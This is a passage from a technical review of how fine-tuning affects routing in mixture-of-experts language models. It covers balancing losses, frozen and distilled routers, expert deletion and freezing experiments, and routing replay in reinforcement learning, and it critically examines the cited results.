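The balancing loss never outperformed the anchor. Compared with plain SFT, it raised scores by at most 0.8 points and lowered them by as much as 9.2, so a developer has little reason to leave it on. Some of its gaps with the anchor are small, though, and the 0.16-point gap for Qwen3-30B on coding is within the noise.

Whether anchoring improves on dropping the loss depends on the model and the data. It gave large gains only on Moonlight with the small datasets. On Qwen3-30B, plain SFT was about as good as anchoring on mathematics, and on coding it was better than both anchors that Lee and colleagues tried. They say they can't predict which base models will benefit. They give no untuned scores for Qwen3-30B, so it isn't clear how much any of these fine-tunes improved it. The untuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 10.7 on the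 same nine tests.

Moonlight's developers balanced it with a bias and, as Hernanz notes, without a balancing loss, so the loss was new to its router when Lee and colleagues applied it. DeepSeek-V2-Lite did have a balancing loss in pretraining, and restoring it made almost no difference. This would make sense if a router already trained with the loss has less to change, but then the loss should have hurt Moonlight in all three of its rows, and it hurt only in the longest run. That run, on 94,000 examples, takes about 3,700 steps at the same settings, compared with 782 for the small datasets, so the loss may have needed the extra steps to do damage. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of steps alone.

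Moonlight's balancing bias may also complicate the comparison. Lee and colleagues say that they turned off its updates in the Router Prior Bias runs. They don't say whether the updates were off in the plain SFT runs, which they describe as using the prediction loss alone. If the updates were still on, individual biases could have moved by up to 0.78 in 782 steps, and plain SFT would have included balancing. That would explain why anchoring had a large advantage only on Moonlight, the one model with such a bias. The OpenR1 result is evidence against this explanation. That run was almost five times as long, so the biases would have had more time to do harm, yet plain SFT came within a point of the anchored model. Rerunning plain SFT with the updates explicitly off would settle the question.

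*Adaptive and Fine-grained Module-wise Expert Pruning for Efficient LoRA-MoE Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a smaller comparison on a different kind of model, in which the experts are new LoRA modules first trained during the fine-tune. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 91.45% without the balancing loss and 91.32% with it, a difference too small to matter. The loss may have done so little harm because these experts had no pretrained routing for it to disturb. The routing settled within the first 100 steps, and the paper proposes switching the loss off at that point.

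### Freezing the router

Many developers avoid choosing what to do with the balancing loss by not training the router. Unsloth, a popular tool for fine-tuning open models on modest hardware, disables router training by default, on the grounds that it is "not a good idea". Neither Unsloth nor NVIDIA, which gives similar advice, publishes measurements to support it.

A developer can also leave the balancing loss on without knowing it. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5* guide describes this happening in the company's reinforcement learning software. One version read the loss weight, 0.001, from the Qwen3.5 models' settings file and added the loss to training without notice. NVIDIA says the loss conflicted with the training objective and severely reduced accuracy, and it now sets the weight to 0 in its recipes. With the loss off, accuracy on held-out problems rose from about 0.33 to 0.69 over 100 steps. The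 guide gives no matching figures for a run with the loss on, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

Freezing the router doesn't hold the routes in place, since the hidden states still change. Lee and colleagues expect freezing to limit adaptation because a frozen router can't learn to send the new domain to better experts, but they don't measure this effect.

The clearest direct comparison of a frozen and a trainable router comes from reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that load balance collapsed within 20 steps when the router was trainable but held when it was frozen. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model in that setting generates its own training text as it trains.

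### Distilling from the old router

*Dynamic Expert Specialization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DES-MoE, which lets the router train but adds a distillation loss that penalizes differences between its expert probabilities and the pretrained router's on the same hidden state. The weight of this loss falls steadily from 1 at the start of fine-tuning towards 0 at the end, while the weight of the task loss rises from 0 towards 1.

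They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite on six kinds of data at once: mathematics, code, customer-service summaries, legal judgments, translation from Cherokee, and turning spoken-style requests into structured commands. Training has three phases:

| Share of training | What trains |
|---|---|
| First 20% | The router and the rest of the network, except the experts |
| Next 50% | The router and the experts that the current domain uses most |
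| Last 30% | Only the experts that the current domain uses most |

The method counts an expert as used by a domain if the domain's inputs are routed to it at least 60% as often as to the domain's most-used expert. If two domains use the same expert, the method copies it so that each domain can train its own. Every training example therefore needs a domain label.

The router freezes after 70% of training, so the distillation weight never drops below 0.3 while the router can still change. This constrains the router more than the description of the penalty suggests. The method also replaces the pretrained router, a single matrix, with a small two-layer network. Li and colleagues say that copying the old weights into the second layer preserves the original routing at the start, but the first layer starts from random weights, so the copy alone can't do that. The new router probably has to learn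 the old routes through the distillation penalty early in training.

On eight tests of the six domains, DES-MoE averaged 51.6, compared with 33.6 for the untuned model, 46.6 for ordinary fine-tuning of all weights on the mixed data, and 51.0 for six separate models, each trained on one domain. On seven tests of general ability, DES-MoE averaged 62.4, the same as the untuned model, while ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data lowered the average to 55.5.

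Most of that protection seems to come from restricting which experts train. Without this restriction, the general score fell to 55.6, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Without the new router, it fell to 59.8, and the average over the six domains fell from 51.6 to 48.9. Removing the new router also removes its distillation penalty, so it is unclear whether that 2.7-point drop came from losing the penalty or the larger router.

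Li and colleagues also added their trainable router to expert-specialized fine-tuning, an existing method that trains only a fixed set of experts and freezes everything else, including the router. The domain average fell from 47.2 to 46.8 and the general score from 58.6 to 57.3, which suggests that the frozen router was not holding the method back. Li and colleagues give no spread between runs, so the drop in the domain average may be noise. The trainable experts had been chosen for the old routing, so a router that changes can send tokens to experts that are frozen.

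## Ablations: removing, freezing or rebuilding rarely used experts

Keeping a router near its old behaviour is worthwhile only if the experts it would otherwise neglect have some value. Several experiments test this by removing, overwriting or freezing experts, and their results seem to conflict. He and colleagues deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in two models and lost more than 10 points on mathematics problems. Li and Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training*, overwrote half of a model's experts before fine-tuning and got better results. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELLoRA*, also got better results by leaving little-used experts untrained. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because nearly all the scores come from the domain being tuned and the few from outside it are much less encouraging.

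### Rarely used on which text?

Whether an expert is rarely used depends on the text. Manzoni found that in OLMoE, the busiest experts for code and for Wikipedia overlap about as much as expected by chance. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports even less overlap in a 35-billion-parameter model that selects eight of 256 experts in each of 40 layers. The 64 busiest experts for each kind of text had 16% in common, compared with 25% expected by chance. Yet over 500,000 tokens of either kind, no layer had more than one expert that never ran, and most had none.

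Experts that are each rarely used can still account for many selections together. In the same model, the less-used half of the experts in each layer received about 11% of the routing on Wikipedia and 19% on code. Each token involves 320 expert selections across all layers. If those shares count selections, between 36 and 60 of the 320 go to the less-used half, so deleting that half would change the computation for practically every token.

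### Deleting them without retraining

He and colleagues worked with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer and four selected, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, with 64 experts and six selected. They ranked the experts in each layer by how often the router chose them on a sample of training data, deleted the lowest, and tested the models on seven sets of mathematics word problems. They did no training before or after. As a comparison, they kept every expert but ran fewer for each token. These are the average scores:

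| Change to the untuned model | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Keep the most-used 75% of experts | 64.5 | 69.4 |
| Keep the most-used 50% | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| Keep the most-used 25% | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Keep all experts, run one fewer per token | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Keep all experts, run half as many per token | 70.3 | 71.6 |

In both models, removing the least-used quarter of the experts hurt performance more than running half as many experts. Ranking experts by the size of their outputs instead of by usage gave almost the same scores on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (70.0 with three quarters of the experts and 60.6 with half). He and colleagues conclude that rarely selected experts hold indispensable knowledge, spread in fragments across many of them.

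The experiment is better evidence that rarely used experts are indispensable than that they hold knowledge. A model that has lost a quarter of its experts has to send some tokens to experts that never trained on them, and the resulting errors pass through every later layer. This disruption may cause part of the drop in scores. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is easy to disrupt, since its GSM8K score fell from 82.6 to 57.9 when He and colleagues dropped only the sixth-ranked expert for each token, which deletes no knowledge. Deleting the least-used quarter of experts lowered the score to 49.0, and this one test accounts for nearly half of the model's total drop. The experiment also has no run that deletes a random quarter, so it can't show whether a rarely used expert is worth more or less than an average one.

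Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TEXAS*, did include a random comparison, although they removed far fewer experts. They fine-tuned OLMoE on six tasks and then set the outputs of up to two experts per layer to zero, leaving the routing alone. They chose the experts at random, by how often the task used them, or by how much more active they were on questions that the untuned model answered correctly than on those it got wrong:

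| Test | No masking | Random experts | Most-used experts | Experts linked to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30.8 | 25.8 | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 13.8 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 13.8 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.0 | 48.9 | 48.1 | 46.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 26.9 | 25.6 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

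Frequency of use is evidently only a rough guide to an expert's importance, since masking the experts linked to correct answers did more harm on every task than masking the busiest ones. Deng and colleagues didn't mask rarely used experts as a group. The group linked to correct answers can't contain any, because it was limited to experts among the 16 most active in a layer. The random group comes closest, since three quarters of randomly chosen experts lie outside the busiest quarter. Masking about 3% of the model's experts at random lowered scores by between 0.4 and 5 points. On MBPP, this did slightly more harm than masking the busiest experts, but results varied too much across the three random draws (a standard deviation of 4 points) for the difference to mean much.

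### ExpertCondenser

He and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method, ExpertCondenser, to preserve the information they believe rarely selected experts hold. It turns two experts in each layer into "condenser experts", which run for every token. Unlike a shared expert, a condenser expert has a gate weight that the router sets for each token. The router fills the remaining places with the experts that score highest after a bias is added, as in loss-free balancing. The method uses no balancing loss, and its biases are meant to push experts that the task doesn't need further out of use. Because the condenser experts receive gradient from every token, they avoid the gradient attenuation that affects rarely selected experts, and He and colleagues expect them to absorb information that would otherwise stay scattered.

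They compared it with ordinary SFT, with DenseMixer, and with expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT), the 2024 method that introduced the idea of training only the experts most relevant to a task. After fine-tuning on a mathematics set called Math-7K, the averages over the same seven tests were:

| Model | SFT | ESFT | DenseMixer | ExpertCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 56.4 | 56.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
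| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 65.3 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| OLMoE | 65.2 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.1 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 81.7 |

On commonsense questions, ExpertCondenser beat SFT by 3.8 points on both OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE.

Much of this gain has nothing to do with rarely selected experts. The baselines keep the balancing loss. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dropping that loss from ordinary SFT raised the average from 65.3 to 70.4, which is about two thirds of the whole improvement. The bias added 0.8 points and the condenser experts 1.9. On Qwen1.5-MoE, dropping the loss gave 2.6 points and the condenser experts 4.0. (Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning the same DeepSeek model on other data, found that the loss made less than a point of difference.)

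The choice of which experts became condensers also made little difference. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the two experts with the lowest biases (the default) scored 73.1, two random experts 72.9, the two least active 72.8, and the two most active 72.4. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the order was similar and the spread was 1.6 points. If the method worked by preserving knowledge in rarely selected experts, promoting them should have beaten promoting the most active ones by a wider margin.

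Giving the condenser experts a fixed weight instead of a gate weight removed their benefit on Qwen1.5-MoE (59.3 against 63.4), so the router's control over them matters. Scores also fell when He and colleagues trained with condenser experts and then let the router treat them as ordinary experts at test time. They took this as evidence that the condensers had consolidated the task's information. But scores would probably fall after the same change for any expert that ran on every token in training, wherever its information came from.

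ExpertCondenser changed the router's probabilities very little, as measured by KL divergence from the base model, while SFT and DenseMixer changed them a lot. It changed the layers' outputs more than they did. He et al. conclude that it adapts the experts themselves and leaves the routing intact. However, Qwen1.5-MoE runs four routed experts per token, and forcing two of them to be the same for all text must change which experts many tokens use. KL divergence doesn't capture this change because it compares the router's probabilities, not the experts selected.

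### Overwriting half of the experts

Li and Liu start from the opposite assumption, that experts with little value for the target domain take up space. Their method, UMoE, rebuilds each layer before fine-tuning:

1. The pretrained model reads 1,024 examples from the domain. Each expert gets a score, the average of its gate weight times the length of its output vector, over the tokens that select it. An expert that runs seldom but contributes strongly can score high.
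2. The method deletes the lower-scoring half of each layer's experts.
3. It copies each survivor, along with its router row, into one of the empty places.
4. It adds small random noise to both the original and the copy, so that training can pull them apart.
5. Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights follows, with no balancing loss in the stated objective.

The finished model has as many experts as before and costs the same to run. Li and Liu tested it against direct SFT on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight of 128 experts, using one recipe for five domains:

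| Domain | Test | Direct SFT | UMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Average of six competitions | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to January 2025 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 61.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | τ-bench | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 16.2 | 22.2 |

In tests that varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 0.5 to 4.1 billion tokens, UMoE won all 15 comparisons. On a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, UMoE raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points.

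Deleting experts by frequency of use worked almost as well as deleting them by score. In a smaller mathematics run, direct SFT averaged 37.9, UMoE 43.0, and a version that deleted the least-used experts 42.6. The rebuilding step mattered more. When Li and Liu added noise only to the copies, the router gradually stopped using them and the average fell to 33.6, below direct SFT. The benefit thus comes entirely from replacing the deleted experts with useful ones.

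Their most informative test for rarely used experts came after fine-tuning. They cut each finished model down to the 64 experts per layer with the highest scores:

| Fine-tuned model | All 128 experts | Best 64 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct SFT | 37.85 | 37.73 |
| UMoE | 43.01 | 38.01 |

Li and Liu removed half of the experts after direct SFT and lost 0.12 points. He and colleagues, also testing on mathematics, lost more than 10 points by removing a quarter. The two results come from different models, tests and expert rankings, but training is probably the largest difference. He and colleagues removed experts from models that had not been prepared for it, whereas Li and Liu's model had just trained on about a billion tokens of mathematics. Li and Liu don't report removing experts from the untuned Qwen model, which would show whether fine-tuning made those experts redundant for mathematics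 or they already were.

Direct SFT raised the low-value half's share of selections on mathematics from 25.7% to 41.6%. If both figures come from the same text, at least 15.9% of all selections changed. At the starting loads, an average expert in that half would process 3.2% of the tokens, or about 32 million over the run, which is more than enough to retrain it. So a narrow fine-tune doesn't always concentrate tokens on the experts that were already busy, and an expert that looks expendable at the start can learn a great deal of the new domain.

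Li and Liu tested each UMoE model only on the domain it was tuned for, so their results don't show how well it still writes, translates or refuses harmful requests. A mathematics version has permanently lost half of each layer's pretrained experts, and the routing measurements above suggest that many of those were among the most used for other text.

### Leaving them untrained

Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning method, HELLoRA, starts with a short warm-up run on 10% of the data to count how often each expert runs. It then adds trainable LoRA weights to attention, the router and the busiest experts in each layer (eight of 64 in OLMoE, two of eight in Mixtral and 12 of 64 in DeepSeekMoE). The remaining experts stay frozen.

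Across ten random seeds, OLMoE scored 29.5 on GSM8K with HELLoRA and 26.4 with LoRA on every expert. The differences on Mixtral (68.3 against 67.7) and DeepSeekMoE (35.5 against 35.2) were smaller than the spread between seeds. On code, HELLoRA raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 1.4, 4.9 and 3.2 points for the three models.

Wei and colleagues then varied which eight experts in each OLMoE layer could train:

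| Experts with LoRA | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 26.4 |
| The 8 busiest in that layer | 29.5 |
| 8 chosen at random | 27.1 |
| The 8 least used in that layer | 25.9 |

Even the last version scores far above the untuned model's 1.7, presumably because attention and the router train in every version and the eight idle experts contribute almost nothing. Training all 64 experts did worse than training eight. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because a rarely selected expert learns from a few unrepresentative tokens, so its updates are mostly noise. Another of their runs is consistent with this. Training the 16 busiest experts gave 29.7, so the harm must come from the 48 below them. Their explanation also agrees with the theory of Adam, which moves a rarely selected expert about as far as a busy one when noise dominates its gradient. If the explanation is right, ordinary LoRA changes rarely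 selected experts enough to affect the score even on the task that seldom uses them.

The benefit of freezing rarely used experts is less consistent elsewhere. Deng and colleagues found that ESFT beat LoRA applied to all experts by 0.6 to 1 point, averaged over six tasks, on three models. In the runs by He and colleagues, ESFT matched SFT on Math-7K but scored 3.8 points lower on commonsense questions with OLMoE. Freezing these experts seems to do little harm in the target domain and sometimes helps.

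### Abilities outside the tuned domain

None of the results so far bear on whether a fine-tuned model keeps its other abilities, but two of the groups ran small tests of this.

He and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE on commonsense questions and tested it on the seven mathematics sets. The untuned model averaged 17.8. This average fell to 11.3 after SFT, 11.7 after ESFT, 11.9 after ExpertCondenser and 6.4 after DenseMixer. ESFT froze the experts that the commonsense data used least, yet the model lost about a third of its mathematics score, almost as much as with SFT. The damage must therefore have come through parts that did train, such as the busy experts, or through changes in routing. A change in answer style may also account for some of it, because a model trained to give short answers to commonsense questions may stop working through sums.

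In a second test, He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-MoE on 10,000 general instructions containing no mathematics. The model then averaged 33.1 on seven mathematics sets with ExpertCondenser and 31.5 with SFT. They attribute the difference to the router's probabilities changing less with ExpertCondenser. But SFT did better on three of the sets, including GSM8K (14.4 against 11.7). They also give no score for the untuned model, so it is unclear how much mathematical ability either method preserved.

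Wei and colleagues tested OLMoE on other tasks before and after fine-tuning it with HELLoRA. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, its code score barely changed (13.4 to 13.8), but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 66.8% to 58.4%. After fine-tuning on code, it refused 63.0%. They call the drop modest and say it isn't specific to their method, but they ran no comparison with ordinary LoRA. They also argue that freezing little-used experts protects pretrained abilities. The refusal figures don't support that claim, since refusals fell even though 56 of the 64 experts in every layer were frozen. The code score supports it only weakly, because ordinary LoRA might have preserved that score too.

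Freezing or even replacing experts that the tuned domain rarely selects can do little harm to performance on that domain. The deletion results from He and colleagues are the exception, but those models had no chance to adapt. Only a few small tests measure performance outside the domain, and in these, protecting the weights of little-used experts did not reliably preserve the model's abilities.

### An expert can be needed and still change

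If deleting an expert from a pretrained model hurts performance, the model relied on that expert before fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the expert still does the same job afterward, because fine-tuning may have retrained it or sent its tokens to other experts. If deletion doesn't hurt performance, the expert may still matter on untested text, or another expert may do the same work.

Researchers could use the same deletion to test whether the abilities of rarely used experts survive fine-tuning. They would delete the experts that the fine-tuning domain rarely selects from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, then score both on abilities outside the domain. Suppose the pretrained model loses 10 points on general knowledge. If the fine-tuned model also loses about 10, those experts are probably still doing their old work. If it loses only 2, the model has largely stopped relying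 on them, and its score before the deletion would show whether other experts had taken over the work or the model had lost the ability. None of these groups ran the test, although each already had most of the models and measurements it requires.

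## Reinforcement learning runs: routing that moves between updates

Reinforcement learning is the other common way to fine-tune a model on a narrow task. The model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A run on mathematics problems trains on mathematics text, as a supervised fine-tune would. But the model wrote that text with slightly older weights, so a change in routing can cause harm in a second way.

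### How a changed route distorts the update

One round of a typical run goes as follows:

1. An inference engine, which is software built for fast generation, writes several answers to each problem.
2. A checker scores the answers. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for the same problem.
3. A training engine, which is separate software, computes the probability that the model gives each token of those answers.
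4. The training engine raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Developers often split a batch into parts and update the weights after each part, because generating text is slow.

After the first of these updates, the weights in training are no longer the ones that wrote the text. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio for each token $y_t$:

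$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

If the old weights gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the new ones give it 0.4, the new model would write that token twice as often, so the update counts it double. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also stops the gradient for a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has moved far enough in the intended direction, typically below 0.8 or above about 1.2.

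In a model without experts, a small weight change usually keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one near 1. In a mixture-of-experts model, the same change can send the token to a different expert and shift its probability abruptly. Suppose such a swap, rather than anything the model has learned about the answer, lowers the probability of a token in a wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.30. The ratio is 0.6, so GRPO gives the token no gradient, as if training had already discouraged it enough. If the swap had raised the probability to 0.70, GRPO would have weighted the token's gradient by 1.4.

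*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why such jumps can ruin a run. The correct ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, but training approximates it as 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. For two tokens with ratios of 1.01, the product is 1.0201 and the approximation is 1.02. For two tokens with ratios of 2, the product is 4 and the approximation is 3. Answers can run to thousands of tokens, so a few large ratios can spoil the estimate. A bad update then produces a worse model, which generates the next batch of training answers.

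They also split the ratio by cause:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{engine mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{update drift}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the inference engine assigned to the token when generating it. Engine mismatch is the difference between two programs running the same weights, while update drift comes from changes in the weights. Either can change which experts process a token. An algorithm that corrects only for update drift divides by a probability computed by a different program from the one that generated the token.

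### The same weights in two engines

Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, and the two engines add in different orders. When the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts are nearly tied, this difference is enough to swap them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers. They had one engine answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then passed the same text through the other.

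The two engines chose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions, counting one decision per token per layer. Their choices matched in every layer for 6% of tokens. If mismatches were independent, only about 0.6% of tokens would match across all 48 layers, so the mismatches must cluster on certain tokens. The KL divergence between the engines' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a similar model without experts.

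Their remedy is Rollout Routing Replay. The inference engine records the set of experts $S$ that it selects for each token, and the training engine runs those same experts. It still computes the gate weights from its own scores, so the router continues to train:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

Replay halved the KL divergence and slowed training by about 3%. They then trained on about 100,000 mathematics problems for up to 180 steps, with one update per batch. Some runs used truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's update by the engine-mismatch factor, up to a cap. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

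| Starting model | Method | Best score | Step of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| Instruction-tuned | GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | 105 |
| Instruction-tuned | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None |
| Base | GRPO | 61.7 | 105 |
| Base | GRPO with frozen router | 62.5 | 120 |
| Base | GRPO with TIS | 69.2 | None |
| Base | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | None |

These are the best scores in each run, so they don't show how far a collapsed run fell. In the run that collapsed at step 60, the engines' probabilities came to differ by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%. Replay changed only the routes and the collapses stopped, which is good evidence that routing contributed, although the rise in mismatch alone could have been a symptom of collapse.

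Freezing the router only delayed the collapse. A frozen router still receives hidden states with different rounding errors in the two engines. Freezing did keep expert loads balanced in MiMo-V2.6, but a run with balanced loads can still collapse.

### Drift from the updates

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, address update drift with a method called Router-Shift Policy Optimization (RSPO). It lets the router train freely and measures how far the router's scores have moved for the experts that the old weights selected:

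$$\gamma_t = \exp\!\left(-\,\text{average of } \left|\ln r_{\text{new}} - \ln r_{\text{old}}\right|\right)$$

Here $r$ is the routing score of one selected expert, and the average is over the selected experts in all layers. If every score changes by about 10%, $\gamma_t$ is about 0.9. RSPO multiplies the token's ratio by $\gamma_t$, with a floor so that heavily shifted tokens still count. In the published formula, RSPO then combines the token ratios into a geometric mean for the whole answer, so a shifted token changes the weight of the whole answer, not only its own.

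Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with two updates per batch. On five mathematics tests, the untuned model averaged 74.2, GRPO 71.5 and RSPO 77.1. GSPO and GMPO, two existing methods that also use geometric means but do not account for routing, both averaged 76.4. Most of RSPO's advantage over GRPO therefore probably comes from the geometric mean. The remaining 0.7 points could be noise, since they report no repeated runs.

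They also tracked the share of tokens whose routing matched that of the previous policy. It rose steadily during training, though they plot it without giving values. They attribute the rise to RSPO's reweighting, but any run that stabilizes would show a similar rise.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to control the router directly. In separate runs, they froze it, copied the old router's scores, and reused the old selections. None of these stabilized training enough, so they concluded that rigid control doesn't work.

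### Why the replay results disagree

The two groups tested different kinds of replay. Zhang and colleagues reused the routes that the old weights produced in the training engine, which can reduce update drift but does not fix engine mismatch. Ma and colleagues point out that this older kind of replay has no effect when there is one update per batch, because the old and new weights are then the same.

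This difference isn't the whole explanation, because the older replay has helped elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of replay on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. With two updates per batch, training collapsed early without replay, and the older replay did better than Ma and colleagues' version. With four or eight updates, Ma and colleagues' version did better.

The small test model is a more likely reason. Zhang and colleagues tried replay only on a 385-million-parameter model trained on a number puzzle called Countdown. Each layer has eight experts and selects one per token, so replaying an outdated choice replaces the layer's whole routed output. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it usually replaces the least important of the eight selected experts. The benefit of replay also varies between larger models. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PR²* that the older replay method raised average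 scores by about 3 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B, while its effect on OLMoE ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.7.

Zheng and colleagues also contradict Ma and colleagues. With one update per batch, they found that Rollout Routing Replay reduced engine mismatch but brought no gain, and that it couldn't rescue a run that lacked the engine-mismatch correction. They suggest the results differ because Ma and colleagues' runs were short and used 16-bit inference instead of Zheng and colleagues' 8-bit inference.

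The difference in precision is a plausible explanation because replay can correct only the part of the mismatch that comes from routing. Rounding the weights also changes what each expert outputs, which Sakthivel and colleagues blamed for nearly all the added loss in their 4-bit experiment. The scores with 8-bit inference in *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also fit this explanation. TIS, which corrects token probabilities whatever the cause of the mismatch, beat replay in all the paper's runs with one, four or 16 updates per batch, whereas Ma and colleagues found the opposite at 16 bits.

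### Which experts receive the gradient

Correcting probabilities doesn't determine which experts are trained. Jin and colleagues give the example of two experts that produce the same output for a token. Swapping one for the other leaves every probability unchanged, so the ratio is exactly 1, but the gradient goes to a different expert.

With replay, each token's gradient goes to the experts recorded when the model generated it, and an expert that only the current router would choose gets none from that token. Dong and colleagues call this router staleness and worry that it gives too little training to the experts the updated model is about to use. Ma and colleagues see it as an advantage because they argue that training experts that took no part in generating an answer adds noise.

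Replay computes the gradient along the recorded routes, which improves a model that must follow them, but the finished model will use its own. Zheng and colleagues count this mismatch as a bias, though replay does keep the ratios close to 1.

The bias should be modest if few routes change within a batch. Dong and colleagues measured these changes on Qwen3-30B-A3B at the end of a GRPO run with two updates per batch. The updated router still picked all eight recorded experts for 76.9% of combinations of token and layer, and changed only one expert for another 19.6%. About 97% of the selections therefore stayed the same. The starvation is also brief, because the updated router chooses the routes for the next batch. Supervised fine-tuning of Moonlight changed more than half of the selections, but over a whole run.

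PR² (Predictive Routing Replay) tries to remove the remaining staleness. While the model writes its answers, PR² adds a small correction to each router, trained to predict how the router will score experts after the coming updates. Training then replays the predicted routes. The share of cases with no changed expert rose from 88.8% with the older replay to between 91.3% and 92.2%. With two updates per batch, the average score on four mathematics competitions rose from 37.6 to 46.8. The gains over the older replay were 1 to 3 points on Moonlight and less than 1 point on OLMoE.

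Nine points is a large gain for such a small improvement in agreement. PR² also changes how the model routes while generating text, so the model trains on different answers, which could account for some of the gain.

Router Drift Control filters out answers instead of using replay. For each answer, it compares how often the two engines used each expert, averages the difference over the layers, and discards the 8% of answers with the largest difference. The model trains on the remaining answers using its current routes, and TIS corrects the probabilities. Because the score compares expert loads, it can miss route changes that leave those loads the same.

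Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. These are the averages of the best scores on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Training setup | GRPO | Replay | TIS | TIS with drift control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 4 updates per batch | 56.5 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| 16 updates per batch | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
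| Generation and training running at the same time | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

Adding drift control to TIS made no difference with one update per batch and gained about 5 points in the two settings with the most outdated text. This is expected if drift control removes harm from changed routes. But the comparison did not include runs that discarded a random 8% of answers, or the 8% with the largest difference in token probabilities, so the gain may not depend on routing information.

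These runs provide little evidence about abilities outside the trained task. Jin and colleagues tested their models on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but they give no score for the untuned model, so it isn't clear whether mathematics training preserved or damaged the models' ability to solve such puzzles.

### Router weights and expert weights

One group compared how far reinforcement learning moves the router and the experts. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-DeepThinker*, trained Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B to reason about recordings, in two stages with about 39,000 and 29,000 questions. They measured the size of the change in each set of weights, relative to the size of the original weights:

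| Layer, first stage | Router | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 45 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 |

The second stage showed the same pattern with slightly smaller changes. He and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches reasoning by reorganizing routes rather than changing the knowledge stored in the experts.

The table supports a narrower claim, because the router changed three times as much as the experts in layer 45, but the experts changed almost four times as much as the router in layer 0. Relative change also depends on the weights' initial size, because Adam-type optimizers move small weights about as far as large ones.

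The size of a change in router weights doesn't show how much routing changed either. If the scores of a layer's 128 experts followed a bell curve, a random change of 0.18% in every router row would replace the eighth expert for only about one token in 60 in that layer. Training changes the rows in consistent directions, so the real effect could be larger, but the hidden states moved much further. In the same model, their cosine distance from the original was about 0.04 by layer 40, a shift perpendicular to their original direction of about 28% of their length. Any large change in routing probably came mostly from the change in hidden states, and so partly from the attention and expert weights in earlier layers.

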